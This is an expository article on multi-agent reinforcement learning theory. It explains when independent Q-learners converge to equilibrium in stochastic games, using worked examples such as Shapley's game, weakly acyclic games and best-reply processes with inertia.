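# How independent reinforcement learners converge to equilibrium, and what exploration phases do

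## What are independent learners, and what would it mean for them to converge?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that have earned high rewards. Most of the theory concerns one agent in an environment whose rules stay the same. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and each agent's surroundings keep changing because the others change their behaviour as they learn. The simplest approach is to use independent learners, each of which runs a single-agent algorithm on its own actions and rewards without observing those of the others.

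Rival firms' pricing programs, radios on a shared channel, or robots in one warehouse may learn at the same time, and testing each one alone doesn't assure a designer of how the group will behave. The outcome can also affect outsiders. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) cites work in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level.

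### One agent: Markov decision processes and Q-learning

The usual model of a single agent's problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a finite set of states s, a finite set of actions a, a reward r(s, a), and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the odds of each next state s′. Those odds depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's action, or odds over actions, in each state; a deterministic policy picks one definite action per state. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

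r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of an immediate one.

The Q-function gives the discounted reward that the agent expects from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ max_b Q(s′, b) ],

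where E averages over the next state s′ and b runs over the actions available there. Q stands on both sides, so it is a fixed point: put the right function into the right-hand side and the same function comes out. Only one function has this property. If two candidates differ by at most D anywhere, then after one pass through the right-hand side they differ by at most γD, and repeated passes squeeze the gap to nothing. Once the agent has Q, an optimal policy follows at once: in every state, take an action with the highest Q-value.

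An agent that does not know r or P cannot solve the equation directly. Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan published in 1992, estimates the solution from experience. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′. It then changes a single entry of its table of estimates Q̂:

Q̂(s, a) ← Q̂(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q̂(s′, b) − Q̂(s, a) ].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each new sample moves the estimate. For example, suppose a robot's current estimate for "go forward in the corridor" is 5. It goes forward, receives a reward of 2, and reaches a loading dock where the highest estimated value of any action is 10. With γ = 0.9, the sample is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, which is 6 more than the estimate. With α = 0.1, the new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × 6 = 5.6. If the same thing happens again, the estimate rises to 6.14.

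These estimates converge to the true Q-function under conditions that Tsitsiklis proved sufficient in 1994 and that *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) sets out. The agent must keep trying every action in every state forever. For each state-action pair, the learning rates must sum to infinity, so that no early error is too large to correct, while their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise from individual samples dies away. A rate of 1/n at the n-th visit satisfies both requirements. The same r and the same P must also generate all the data, a condition that is easy to overlook because it is already part of the definition of a Markov decision process.

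### Several agents: stochastic games

In a stochastic game, which Shapley introduced in 1953, N agents share one such environment. In each state s, all agents act at once. The state and their joint action a = (a¹, …, aᴺ) determine each agent's reward rⁱ(s, a) and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′. A stochastic game with one agent is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state is a matrix game played repeatedly with the same payoff table.

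Write a⁻ⁱ and π⁻ⁱ for the actions and policies of everyone except agent i, and suppose for the moment that π⁻ⁱ never changes. Agent i then has a well-defined Q-function against those policies. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, give its Bellman equation for costs to be minimised; for rewards it reads

Qⁱ(s, aⁱ; π⁻ⁱ) = E[ rⁱ(s, aⁱ, a⁻ⁱ) + γ max_b Qⁱ(s′, b; π⁻ⁱ) ].

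The average is now over both the other agents' actions, which follow π⁻ⁱ(s), and the next state. Averaging over the others' actions first turns the reward rⁱ(s, aⁱ, a⁻ⁱ) into r̄ⁱ(s, aⁱ) and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, aⁱ, a⁻ⁱ) into P̄ⁱ(s′ | s, aⁱ), both of which depend only on the state and agent i's own action. The result is the single-agent Bellman equation with r̄ⁱ in place of r and P̄ⁱ in place of P. For agent i, the other agents are now part of the environment, and as long as they keep their policies fixed, it can learn its Q-function by ordinary Q-learning.

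*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) includes a small game that shows how much r̄ⁱ depends on the other agents. Two agents each choose between two actions, and both earn 10 if their choices match and 0 if they differ. The game has one state and no future rewards. If the partner picks the first action with probability p, an agent's Q-values for the two actions are 10p and 10(1 − p). Both equal 5 when the partner chooses at random, so neither action looks better. When the partner has settled on the first action, they are 10 and 0. The correct Q-values therefore change with the partner's policy, even though the payoff table stays the same. If that policy drifts while the agent is still learning, the agent's samples come from different decision processes, and the convergence theorem no longer applies. This is the root cause of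 ordinary Q-learning's failures when several agents learn at once.

### What an independent learner observes

At each step t, an independent learner in a stochastic game has observed only the current and past states, its own past actions, and the rewards it received for them. It knows its own action set and discount factor, but not the transition probabilities or its reward function. It does not observe the other agents' actions, rewards or policies, and need not even know that other agents exist. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) represents the learner's observations as a record to which each step adds its action, its reward and the next state.

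Independent learners don't observe other agents' actions directly, but the state can still carry some information about them. Arslan and Yüksel simulate a repeated dilemma in which the state shows, with a small chance of error, whether both agents cooperated in the previous round. A learner can therefore react to what its partner did without seeing the action itself.

A joint action learner also records the other agents' actions. Claus and Boutilier drew this distinction for games without states. In their matching game, an independent learner keeps two values, one for each of its own actions. A joint action learner keeps four, one for each pair of actions, and estimates how often its partner plays each action. Over 100 simulated runs, joint action learners coordinated only somewhat faster, because averaging the four values using those estimates gives roughly the two values that an independent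 learner learns directly.

Learning from joint actions also requires a table that grows quickly as agents are added. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) points out that the number of joint actions is exponential in the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions in every state, whereas an independent learner's table has five entries per state however many other agents there are. Rawat notes that Nash-Q, a joint action learner by Hu and Wellman that computes an equilibrium at each update, also requires every agent to observe all the others' rewards.

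Researchers define "independent learners" differently. *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) uses the term for learners that have exactly the information described above. Other authors call any agent "independent" if it updates in its own interest without coordinating, and Ozdaglar and colleagues include learners that observe their opponent's moves. To avoid confusion, Yongacoglu and colleagues recommend "local action learner". Game theorists call a learning rule "radically uncoupled" if it depends on neither the opponent's actions nor the opponent's payoffs.

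### Best replies and equilibria

If independent learners do converge, the natural outcome is an equilibrium, a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best reply to the rest. A best reply is a policy that does at least as well as any other, from every state, against the current policies of the other agents. When those policies are fixed, agent i faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so it always has a deterministic best reply, which picks an action that maximises Qⁱ(s, · ; π⁻ⁱ) in each state s. In an ε-equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε, from any starting state, by changing its policy alone.

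An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for the agents. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, suppose two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator loses 1. Defecting is the better reply to either choice, so in the only equilibrium both agents defect and get 0.

Fink proved in 1964 that every finite discounted stochastic game has an equilibrium, but the agents' policies may have to randomise. Matching pennies, for example, has no deterministic equilibrium. Two agents each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match, and loses 1 to the second if they differ. Whatever fixed pair of faces they show, one agent is losing and would win by turning its coin over. If they play for ever with γ = 0.9, a fixed pair is worth 10 to the winner and −10 to the loser, who could gain 20 by switching. So no deterministic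 joint policy is an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 20. In the only equilibrium, both agents choose heads with probability one half.

Matching pennies also poses a problem for Q-learning in particular. At the equilibrium, heads and tails have the same Q-value, 0, for both agents. Even a perfectly accurate Q-function therefore doesn't show that an agent should play each half the time, because always playing heads is equally consistent with those values. An agent that derives its policy from its Q-values has nothing to keep it at the equilibrium. For this reason, Arslan and Yüksel aim for deterministic equilibria and study games that have them, including team problems, in which all agents share one reward function.

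### What "convergence" can mean

The weakest-sounding claim is that the Q-estimates converge. This is informative when the other agents' policies are fixed, because the limit is then the true Q-function against them. But convergence of the estimates alone doesn't tell us how the agents behave. If two agents in the prisoner's dilemma above always choose at random and only record their payoffs, their estimates converge to 1 for cooperation and 2.5 for defection, but neither agent's policy is ever a best reply.

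The convergence claims that matter for behaviour are those about policies, and the strongest of these is almost sure convergence. It means that, with probability 1, the joint policy eventually settles on one particular equilibrium and never changes again. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) applies the same notion to play, requiring that on almost every path the agents play an equilibrium from some point on. The two versions differ slightly for learners that keep experimenting, because their policies may have settled while they still occasionally take random actions.

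Learners that settle do not necessarily settle at an equilibrium either. Rawat's survey describes two properties that Bowling and Veloso proposed in 2002. A learner is "rational" if it finds a best reply whenever the others settle on fixed policies, and "convergent" if it settles when it plays against copies of itself. These definitions imply that a group of learners with both properties ends at an equilibrium. Rawat classes independent Q-learning as rational but not convergent.

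A weaker claim, and the one most often proved for these algorithms, is that at each sufficiently late update the joint policy is an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ chosen in advance. This allows the agents to leave equilibrium infinitely often. For example, a process might leave equilibrium with probability 0.01 at each update and, when away, return with probability 0.19. In the long run it is at equilibrium 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.01) = 95 per cent of the time, so it satisfies the claim for any δ above 0.05.

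Convergence in probability lies between these two. It means that the probability of being at equilibrium tends to 1, but it does not imply that the agents ever stop changing their policies. Suppose they were off equilibrium at the k-th update with probability 1/k, independently each time. That probability tends to 0, but because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, they would keep leaving equilibrium forever. If the probability were 1/k² instead, they would eventually stay at equilibrium. Arslan and Yüksel prove all three guarantees for the policies of one algorithm, which uses exploration phases during which every agent keeps its policy fixed apart from occasional random actions. Phases above a certain length give the 1 − δ guarantee, phases whose length grows without bound give convergence in probability, and phases that grow fast enough give almost sure convergence.

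Other claims concern average play, meaning the frequencies with which agents have used their actions since the start. These frequencies can match an equilibrium even when the agents' behaviour does not match one at any single step. For example, two agents in matching pennies who cycle through the four pairs of faces in a fixed order each show heads half the time, as the equilibrium requires, but anyone who has spotted the pattern can predict every move. In Claus and Boutilier's matching game, two agents who alternate between the two actions but always choose opposite ones also use each action half the time. Choosing independently at random with those frequencies is an equilibrium worth an average of 5 a step, but these agents earn 0 because their actions never match.

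One remedy is to judge the frequencies of joint actions instead of each agent's separately. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no agent would have done better on average by committing beforehand to one fixed policy while the others played as they did. The alternating pair fails this test, since either agent would have earned 5 per step by repeating one action. The condition is still weaker than ordinary equilibrium. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) studies agents that each control a separate state process and observe only that process and their own rewards. For arbitrary reward functions, each agent's average shortfall against the best fixed policy after n steps shrinks roughly like 1/√n, so average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. To show that the policies themselves approach an ε-equilibrium, Etesami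 also has to assume variational stability, which loosely means that every agent's incentives point towards the equilibrium whatever the agents' current policies are.

What can be proved depends on the game and on what the agents observe. According to *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026), uncoupled learning, in which no agent's rule depends on the others' reward functions, cannot guarantee convergence to equilibrium in general classes of games. The theorem behind this claim, which Hart and Mas-Colell published in 2003, is narrower and covers deterministic rules in continuous time. Uncoupled rules that search at random can converge. In Hart and Mas-Colell's 2006 paper, each agent repeats its action if the last two joint actions were identical and its own was a best reply, and otherwise chooses at random. Eventually the agents play the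 same equilibrium twice in a row by chance, and from then on none of them changes its action. Play therefore converges almost surely in every matrix game that has a deterministic equilibrium.

Those agents, however, see everyone's actions and know their own reward functions, so each can check for certain whether it is playing a best reply. An independent learner has to estimate this from noisy rewards and will sometimes be wrong. *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) showed that an agent's own payoffs can still be enough. In any finite two-player matrix game, its learners are at an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at every sufficiently late time. Germano and Lugosi later refined the method to reach almost sure convergence.

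## Why can ordinary Q-learning fail when several agents learn at once?

The single-agent convergence theorem requires that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, that its learning rates shrink suitably, and that all the data come from one unchanging decision process. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) also assumed bounded rewards and a table with one entry per state-action pair. In *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, Tsitsiklis (1994) showed that the rewards need only have finite variance, and that the agent may choose what to try next based on what it has learned. The earlier proof implicitly excluded such choices, although any agent that acts on its estimates makes them.

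Most of these conditions still hold when several agents learn at once. Rewards in a finite game are bounded, the designer still sets the learning rates, and agents that keep experimenting can still try every action. But the decision process no longer stays fixed. The environment becomes non-stationary, meaning that the odds of each reward and each next state shift as the other agents learn. Yongacoglu and colleagues describe the agent's task as optimising against a moving target.

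Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof shows where Q-learning can fail when several agents learn at once. The proof uses an imaginary card game. The agent records each step on a card, with the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate, and stacks the cards with the newest on top. To "replay" action a in state s, it searches down from the top for a card with that state and action. It accepts the card with a probability equal to the learning rate written there, and otherwise discards it and keeps searching. After accepting a card, it collects the reward, moves to the next state on the card, and continues with the cards underneath. If it reaches the bottom, it receives its initial estimate. The agent's current table is the exact Q-function of this card game. As the deck grows, the probabilities in the game approach those of the real environment, so the table approaches the true Q-function.

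When a partner is learning too, the table is still exactly right for the card game. But the deck now mixes cards from many versions of the partner, so the card game need not resemble the environment the agent faces at any given time. With learning rates of 1/n, old cards count as much as new ones. In Claus and Boutilier's matching game, for example, a match earns each agent 10. If an agent has tried the first action 900 times and the partner has matched it every time, the agent estimates its value at 10. If the partner then switches to the second action for good, the true value of the first action drops to 0 at once, but the estimate is still 5 after 900 more tries. Leslie and Collins (2002), in *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games*, trace several known problems with independent learners to this kind of lag. A constant learning rate would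 shorten the lag, but the estimates would then keep fluctuating with the noise in individual rewards.

### One proof per agent

The single-agent theorem can't be applied to each agent in turn, because the argument would be circular. The theorem covers the first agent only if the second agent's policy stays fixed. That policy keeps changing until the second agent's estimates settle, and the theorem guarantees that they settle only if the first agent's policy stays fixed. Convergence is therefore hard to prove, but one can prove what follows from it. Leslie and Collins show that if their learners' estimates and policies converge, the estimates are correct and the policies form a smoothed equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium among agents who choose slightly at random.

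Tsitsiklis's proof suggests another attempt. He writes Q-learning as a noisy search for a fixed point:

Q̂(s, a) ← Q̂(s, a) + α [ F(Q̂)(s, a) − Q̂(s, a) + w ].

Here F(Q̂) is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and w is noise that averages zero given everything that has happened so far. The proof works because F is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two candidate tables to at most γ times what it was. When other agents are also learning, F changes from step to step. Each version is still a contraction but has its own fixed point. Perhaps one could stack all the agents' tables into one large table and show that the combined map is a contraction.

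The matching game shows why this fails. Suppose both agents use the Boltzmann rule, which picks action a with probability proportional to e^(Q̂(a)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. If the partner's estimated value for its first action exceeds that for its second by d, it chooses the first with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−d/τ)). The agent's expected payoff from its own first action then exceeds that from its second by 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. A unit change in d changes p by at most 1/(4τ), so it changes this difference by at most 5/τ.

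The combined map is therefore a contraction only for τ above 5, and its single fixed point is then d = 0, where both agents choose at random and match half the time. At τ = 1 the map has three fixed points, the random one and two where the agents nearly always match. The agents can coordinate reliably only at temperatures where the contraction argument no longer applies. Independent learners do tend to coordinate in this game even without that proof, but in other games the learning itself fails.

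### Shapley's game

In 1964 Shapley introduced a game for two agents with three actions each. One agent picks a row and the other a column. Each cell lists the row agent's reward first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

An agent earns a reward of 1 for playing the action numbered one below the other agent's, counting 3 as one below 1, so that action is always its best reply.

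Start at row 1, column 2, where the row agent earns 1. The column agent does better by moving to column 3, which leaves the row agent with nothing. The row agent replies with row 2, the column agent with column 1, the row agent with row 3, and the column agent with column 2. The row agent then returns to row 1, and they are back where they started:

(1, 2) → (1, 3) → (2, 3) → (2, 1) → (3, 1) → (3, 2) → (1, 2).

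Play does not settle in the three cells outside the cycle, since both agents earn 0 there and a best reply by either leads into the cycle. The only equilibrium is for both agents to choose each action with probability one third.

Shapley used the game as a counterexample to the convergence of fictitious play, a learning rule in which each agent counts the other's past actions and plays a best reply to those frequencies. The averaging slows the cycle but does not damp it. If the agents start at (1, 2) and keep their current action when there is a tie, they spend 1 step at (1, 2), 2 at (1, 3), 4 at (2, 3), and then 7, 12, 19, 29 and 44 steps at the next five action pairs in the cycle. The stays lengthen because each has to outweigh a longer history, and the ratio of each stay to the previous one tends to about 1.47. After these 118 steps, the row agent has chosen row 1 64 per cent of the time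 and row 2 only 9 per cent. The frequencies keep swinging and never converge to one third each.

However, the agents earn more in total by cycling than they would at the equilibrium. One of them earns 1 at every step of the cycle, while their combined payoff at the equilibrium averages only 2/3 per step.

### From fictitious play to Q-learning

In a game with a single state and no future rewards, a Q-learner's update reduces to a running average of the rewards each action has earned. A fictitious player instead counts its opponent's past actions and calculates what each of its own actions would have earned on average against them. A Q-learner cannot count its opponent's actions, but if it tries an action at times spread evenly over the opponent's past play, its average for that action will be close to the fictitious player's.

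Leslie and Collins made this connection precise in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, published in 2005. According to Arslan and Yüksel, the paper ties the long-run behaviour of two Q-learners with Boltzmann choice to that of stochastic fictitious play, in which agents also use the Boltzmann rule but apply it to the payoffs they calculate from the opponent's frequencies. Over long periods the random fluctuations average out, and stochastic fictitious play follows the equation

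dπⁱ/dt = βⁱ(π⁻ⁱ) − πⁱ,

where βⁱ(π⁻ⁱ) is agent i's Boltzmann reply to the other's current mix of actions. Each agent's mix drifts towards that reply, while the reply itself moves.

In Shapley's game the outcome depends on the temperature τ. Near the equilibrium, a small deviation in one agent's mix shifts the other's Boltzmann reply by 1/(3τ) times as much, and the cyclic payoffs rotate the deviation by 120 degrees. In the linearised equations, the fastest-growing deviation grows at rate 1/(6τ) − 1. Every small deviation therefore dies out when τ is above 1/6, but below 1/6 the equilibrium is unstable and the agents' mixes move away from it. Leslie and Collins cite a 1992 thesis by Cowan, which showed that at low temperatures the paths approach a stable cycle. Lowering the temperature so that ordinary Q-learners better exploit their estimates can therefore make them oscillate persistently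 in this game.

Leslie and Collins also proved that, with probability 1, their individual Q-learners converge to a smoothed equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, and in two-player partnership games, where both receive the same reward. In each class, some quantity can move in only one direction. In partnership games, the shared expected reward plus a bonus for randomness rises along the equation above until the agents settle. For zero-sum games, Ozdaglar and colleagues describe the corresponding argument for exact best replies, in which the total amount the two agents could gain by switching to best replies keeps shrinking until it reaches zero. Shapley's game belongs to neither class, because the agents' rewards differ but the winner's 1 does not come at the loser's expense.

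Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, give examples of agents who never coordinate even though they would benefit from it. They propose that agents forget the distant past and occasionally act at random. Because of these examples, Arslan and Yüksel doubt that ordinary Q-learning converges in every two-agent game where, from any starting point, some sequence of best replies leads to an equilibrium. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*, likewise finds no convergence guarantee for independent copies of standard reinforcement-based learners in such games.

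Q-learning can also fail without the Boltzmann rule. *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics* covers learners that usually take the action with the highest estimate and occasionally one at random, in all games with two agents and two actions. In many of these games, the learners reach an equilibrium. But in some they switch back and forth forever, and in a few important ones they behave chaotically and earn more on average than they would at any equilibrium.

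All of these games have a single state. In games with several states, the other agents' learning also changes the probability that an agent's action leads to a given state. In 2015, Arslan and Yüksel knew of no analytical results on ordinary Q-learning in such games.

### Could a better learning rule avoid the problem?

Shapley's game defeats rules based on best replies, which leaves open whether some cleverer rule could succeed everywhere. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, ruled this out for a large class of rules, without assuming that agents try to improve their rewards at all. Their theorem concerns families of games with the same agents and actions, in which every game has exactly one equilibrium. A rule is a differential equation

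dxⁱ/dt = Fⁱ(x; uⁱ) for every agent i,

where x lists all the agents' current strategies and uⁱ is agent i's payoff function. This form already contains several premises. Time is continuous, nothing is random, and the motion depends on the past only through the current x. The rule is also uncoupled, since uⁱ is the only payoff function in it. In addition, F must vary smoothly with x (it has continuous first derivatives), and the equilibrium must be a rest point to which the system returns at an exponential rate after any small disturbance. The theorem states that no such rule reaches the equilibrium from every starting point in every game of the family, provided the family includes all games close enough to a certain critical game.

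One critical game, due to Jordan, has three agents with two actions each. The first agent wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. At the equilibrium, all three choose their first action with probability 1/2. If the third agent's payoffs change slightly, the equilibrium moves to (y, 1/2, 1/2), with y close to 1/2, and the first agent must be at rest there. But the first agent's rule does not depend on the third agent's payoffs, so it must also be at rest at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in the original game. Since this holds for every y near 1/2, the first agent's rule does not pull its strategy back when it alone moves slightly away from 1/2.

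The same reasoning applies to the other two agents, so all three diagonal entries are zero in the matrix of derivatives that describes small disturbances. The matrix's eigenvalues have the same sum as its diagonal entries, so they also add up to zero. Disturbances die out only if all three eigenvalues have negative real parts, but three negative numbers cannot add up to zero, so no rule of this class can work.

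The theorem does not strictly apply to Q-learning, which is noisy, proceeds in discrete steps and, under the Boltzmann rule, has as its target a smoothed equilibrium instead of an exact one. The theorem also does not rule out randomised search. Its proof concerns smooth motion close to the equilibrium, whereas random search procedures, such as those in Hart and Mas-Colell's 2006 paper, can jump to the equilibrium from anywhere and stop there, so the equilibrium doesn't have to attract nearby policies. A rule can also stay near equilibrium most of the time but leave it repeatedly, as Foster and Young's regret testing does.

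Blind search is slow. When agents choose uniformly at random, the average number of steps they need to hit a particular joint action equals the number of joint actions, and a game with several states has many more joint policies than joint actions. Faster uncoupled rules exist for special families of games. Hart and Mas-Colell explain that the theorem allows them because an agent that knows the family can infer something about the others' payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, for instance, an agent that knows its own payoff function also knows its opponent's.

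## When do repeated best replies lead to an equilibrium?

Agents that search at random ignore what they could gain from each change of policy. Best replies are a more obvious guide. We set learning aside for now and assume that every agent knows the game and the others' current policies, so it can compute its best replies exactly. In Shapley's game, even these agents may cycle forever. In other games they always end at an equilibrium, and a graph of the game's best replies shows the difference.

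### The best-reply graph

Each node of the graph is a deterministic joint policy. An agent with two actions in each of two states has four deterministic policies, so a game between two such agents has 16 nodes. An arrow leads from one node to another if only one agent's policy changes and its new policy is a strict best reply. Arslan and Yüksel define a strict best reply as a best reply that earns more than the agent's old policy from at least one state.

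A node with no outgoing arrows is a sink, and the sinks are exactly the deterministic equilibria. If an agent's current policy is not a best reply, some deterministic best reply earns more from at least one state, so an arrow leaves the node.

Claus and Boutilier's matching game has four nodes. The two matched pairs are sinks, and each mismatched pair has an arrow to each sink because either agent could switch to match the other. Matching pennies also has four nodes, but its arrows form a ring with no sink, so best replies never settle.

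### Weakly acyclic games

A game is weakly acyclic if, from every node, at least one path of arrows leads to a sink. The concept goes back to *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), where games have a single state and the nodes are joint actions. Arslan and Yüksel extended the definition to stochastic games by using policies as the nodes.

Teams, in which all agents share one reward function and one discount factor, are weakly acyclic. Let V(s, π) be the expected discounted reward from state s under the joint policy π. By definition, a strict best reply raises V from at least one state and lowers it from none, so every arrow raises the sum of V over all states. A path can therefore never return to a node it has left, and because there are finitely many nodes, it must end at a sink. That sink need not be the team's best joint policy. Matching on the second action would still be an equilibrium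 if it earned 6 instead of 10, because neither agent could gain by changing its policy alone.

The same argument works for Markov potential games, which Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define by a function Φ that tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever agent i alone changes its policy from πⁱ to π̃ⁱ,

Φ(s, π̃ⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) − Φ(s, πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) = Vⁱ(s, π̃ⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) − Vⁱ(s, πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ)

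for every state s, where Vⁱ is the agent's own expected discounted reward. The agents may have different rewards, but each strict best reply raises the sum of Φ over all states, so with finitely many states and actions every path again ends at a sink. In a team, V itself serves as Φ.

A game can have a potential in every state and still have no deterministic equilibrium, as Leonardos and colleagues show with an example. Agent A earns 2 per step in state 0 and nothing in state 1, and agent B earns the reverse. Their actions affect only the next state. The game stays in its current state if the actions match and switches to the other if they differ. Rewards within each state are constant, so each state on its own is a potential game. But in state 0, A gains by matching and B by mismatching, and in state 1 it is the other way round. The agents are therefore playing matching pennies over the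 next state, which rules out a deterministic equilibrium. A potential in every state does guarantee one if the agents' actions don't affect the transitions.

Teams and potential games have no cycles in their graphs. Weakly acyclic games can have cycles, as long as best replies can still lead from every cycle to an equilibrium. *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira, 2011) gives an example from internet routing. Three routers send traffic to one destination. Each can send it directly or forward it to one other router (1 to 3, 3 to 2, and 2 to 1). Each router ranks a route through both of the others first, the direct route second, and a route through only one other router last. In the only equilibrium, all three send directly.

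Suppose that router 3 forwards to router 2 while the other two send directly. Router 3 has the worst of its three routes and would gain by sending directly, which would produce the equilibrium. But router 1 would also gain by forwarding to router 3. If router 1 moves first and router 3 then switches to the direct route, router 1 ends up in router 3's old position. Router 2 can then replace router 1 in the same way, and router 3 can replace router 2, which returns the routers to where they started after six moves. Three of the six nodes on this cycle have an arrow to the equilibrium. If the two routers that could gain at each of these nodes are equally likely to move first, the chance of completing the cycle is 1/8. Shapley's cycle also has six nodes, but none of them has an arrow leaving the cycle.

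*Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* shows that a game is weakly acyclic exactly when it has a "weak potential", a function that rises along some paths of improvements but not necessarily all. One such function is minus the number of arrows on the shortest path to a sink. At every node outside equilibrium, some best reply shortens this path by one arrow, although others may lengthen it. A process that gives every arrow a positive probability will therefore eventually reach a sink.

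### Why agents need inertia

One best-reply process picks a single agent at each step and lets it switch to a randomly chosen strict best reply. This requires a way to decide whose turn it is, and independent learners may not know that other agents exist. Alternatively, all agents can revise their policies at the same time.

Repeated best replies can fail to reach an equilibrium when both agents update at once, even in the matching game. Suppose the first agent plays action 1 and the second plays action 2. Each agent's best reply is to copy the other, so both switch at every update and never match. If only one of them switched, they would reach an equilibrium.

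The problem also arises in other games. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, prove that when two agents have sufficiently many actions, simultaneous best replies quickly fall into a cycle of length two, close to two different equilibria. In their simulations with three or more agents, play usually reached an equilibrium quickly.

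Inertia breaks the symmetry by making an agent that could gain by switching keep its policy with probability λ, independently of the others. With λ = 1/2, two mismatched agents both switch with probability 1/4 and both stay with probability 1/4, and in either case they remain mismatched. With probability 1/2, exactly one switches and they match, after which neither has a reason to move. They need two updates on average to match, and the chance that they are still mismatched after ten is below one in a thousand. For other values of λ, the chance of matching at each update is 2λ(1 − λ), which falls to 0.18 at λ = 0.9.

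*Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young, 1996) uses "inertia" to describe people sometimes repeating their previous choice instead of working out a best reply. Designers of learning algorithms add inertia deliberately as a source of randomness.

### Young's process and how long it takes

Young's best-reply process with inertia applies this rule to any number of agents and policies. At each update, all agents do the following at the same time:

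- An agent whose policy is already a best reply to the others' current policies keeps it.
- Any other agent keeps its policy with probability λ. With probability 1 − λ, it picks one of its deterministic best replies, each with equal probability.

Once the agents reach an equilibrium, none of them switches again. Everywhere else, each arrow in the graph has a positive probability, because one agent may switch while inertia keeps the others from switching. In a weakly acyclic game, the process therefore reaches an equilibrium with probability 1 and stays there.

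Gao, Ma and colleagues (2021) quantify this argument in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games*. Let Mⱼ be the number of deterministic policies of agent j, and consider an arrow along which j moves. Agent j switches with probability 1 − λ and has at most Mⱼ best replies to choose from, so it picks the one the arrow leads to with probability at least (1 − λ)/Mⱼ. Each of the other N − 1 agents keeps its policy with probability at least λ. The process thus follows the arrow with probability at least (1 − λ)λᴺ⁻¹/Mⱼ.

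Now take the shortest path to a sink from each node, and let L be the length of the longest of these paths. From any starting point, the process can reach an equilibrium by following at most L arrows in a row. If it arrives early, it simply stays. The probability of being at equilibrium after L updates is therefore at least

p̂ = [ minⱼ (1 − λ)λᴺ⁻¹ / Mⱼ ]ᴸ.

If the agents don't reach equilibrium within L updates, the same bound applies to the next L updates, wherever they start from. After n blocks of L updates, the probability that they are still not at equilibrium is at most (1 − p̂)ⁿ.

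For example, if two agents have four policies each, λ = 1/2 and L = 2, an arrow has a probability of at least 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16, so p̂ = (1/16)² = 1/256. For 95 per cent certainty, (255/256)ⁿ must fall below 0.05, which takes 766 blocks, or 1,532 updates.

Most games of this size would need far fewer updates, because the calculation assumes the worst case throughout. Dividing by Mⱼ allows for nearly all of an agent's policies being best replies. If each agent that is not already playing a best reply has only one available, an arrow has a probability of at least 1/4, and 94 updates are enough. If the other agent is also already playing a best reply whenever one moves, it is certain to keep its policy, and 22 updates are enough. The bound also counts only one path from each node and assumes that every failure leaves the agents as far from equilibrium as possible. In the matching game,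 it gives a probability of 1/8 per update, although the true probability is 1/2. One factor of two comes from assuming two best replies when there is only one, and the other from counting one path when there are two.

The guarantee is much weaker in larger games. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and an agent with two actions in each of ten states has 1,024 policies. At λ = 1/2, each additional agent also halves the probability that all the others keep their current policies. More inertia helps, because the product (1 − λ)λᴺ⁻¹ is largest at λ = 1 − 1/N. For ten agents, it is about 40 times as large at λ = 0.9 as at 0.5.

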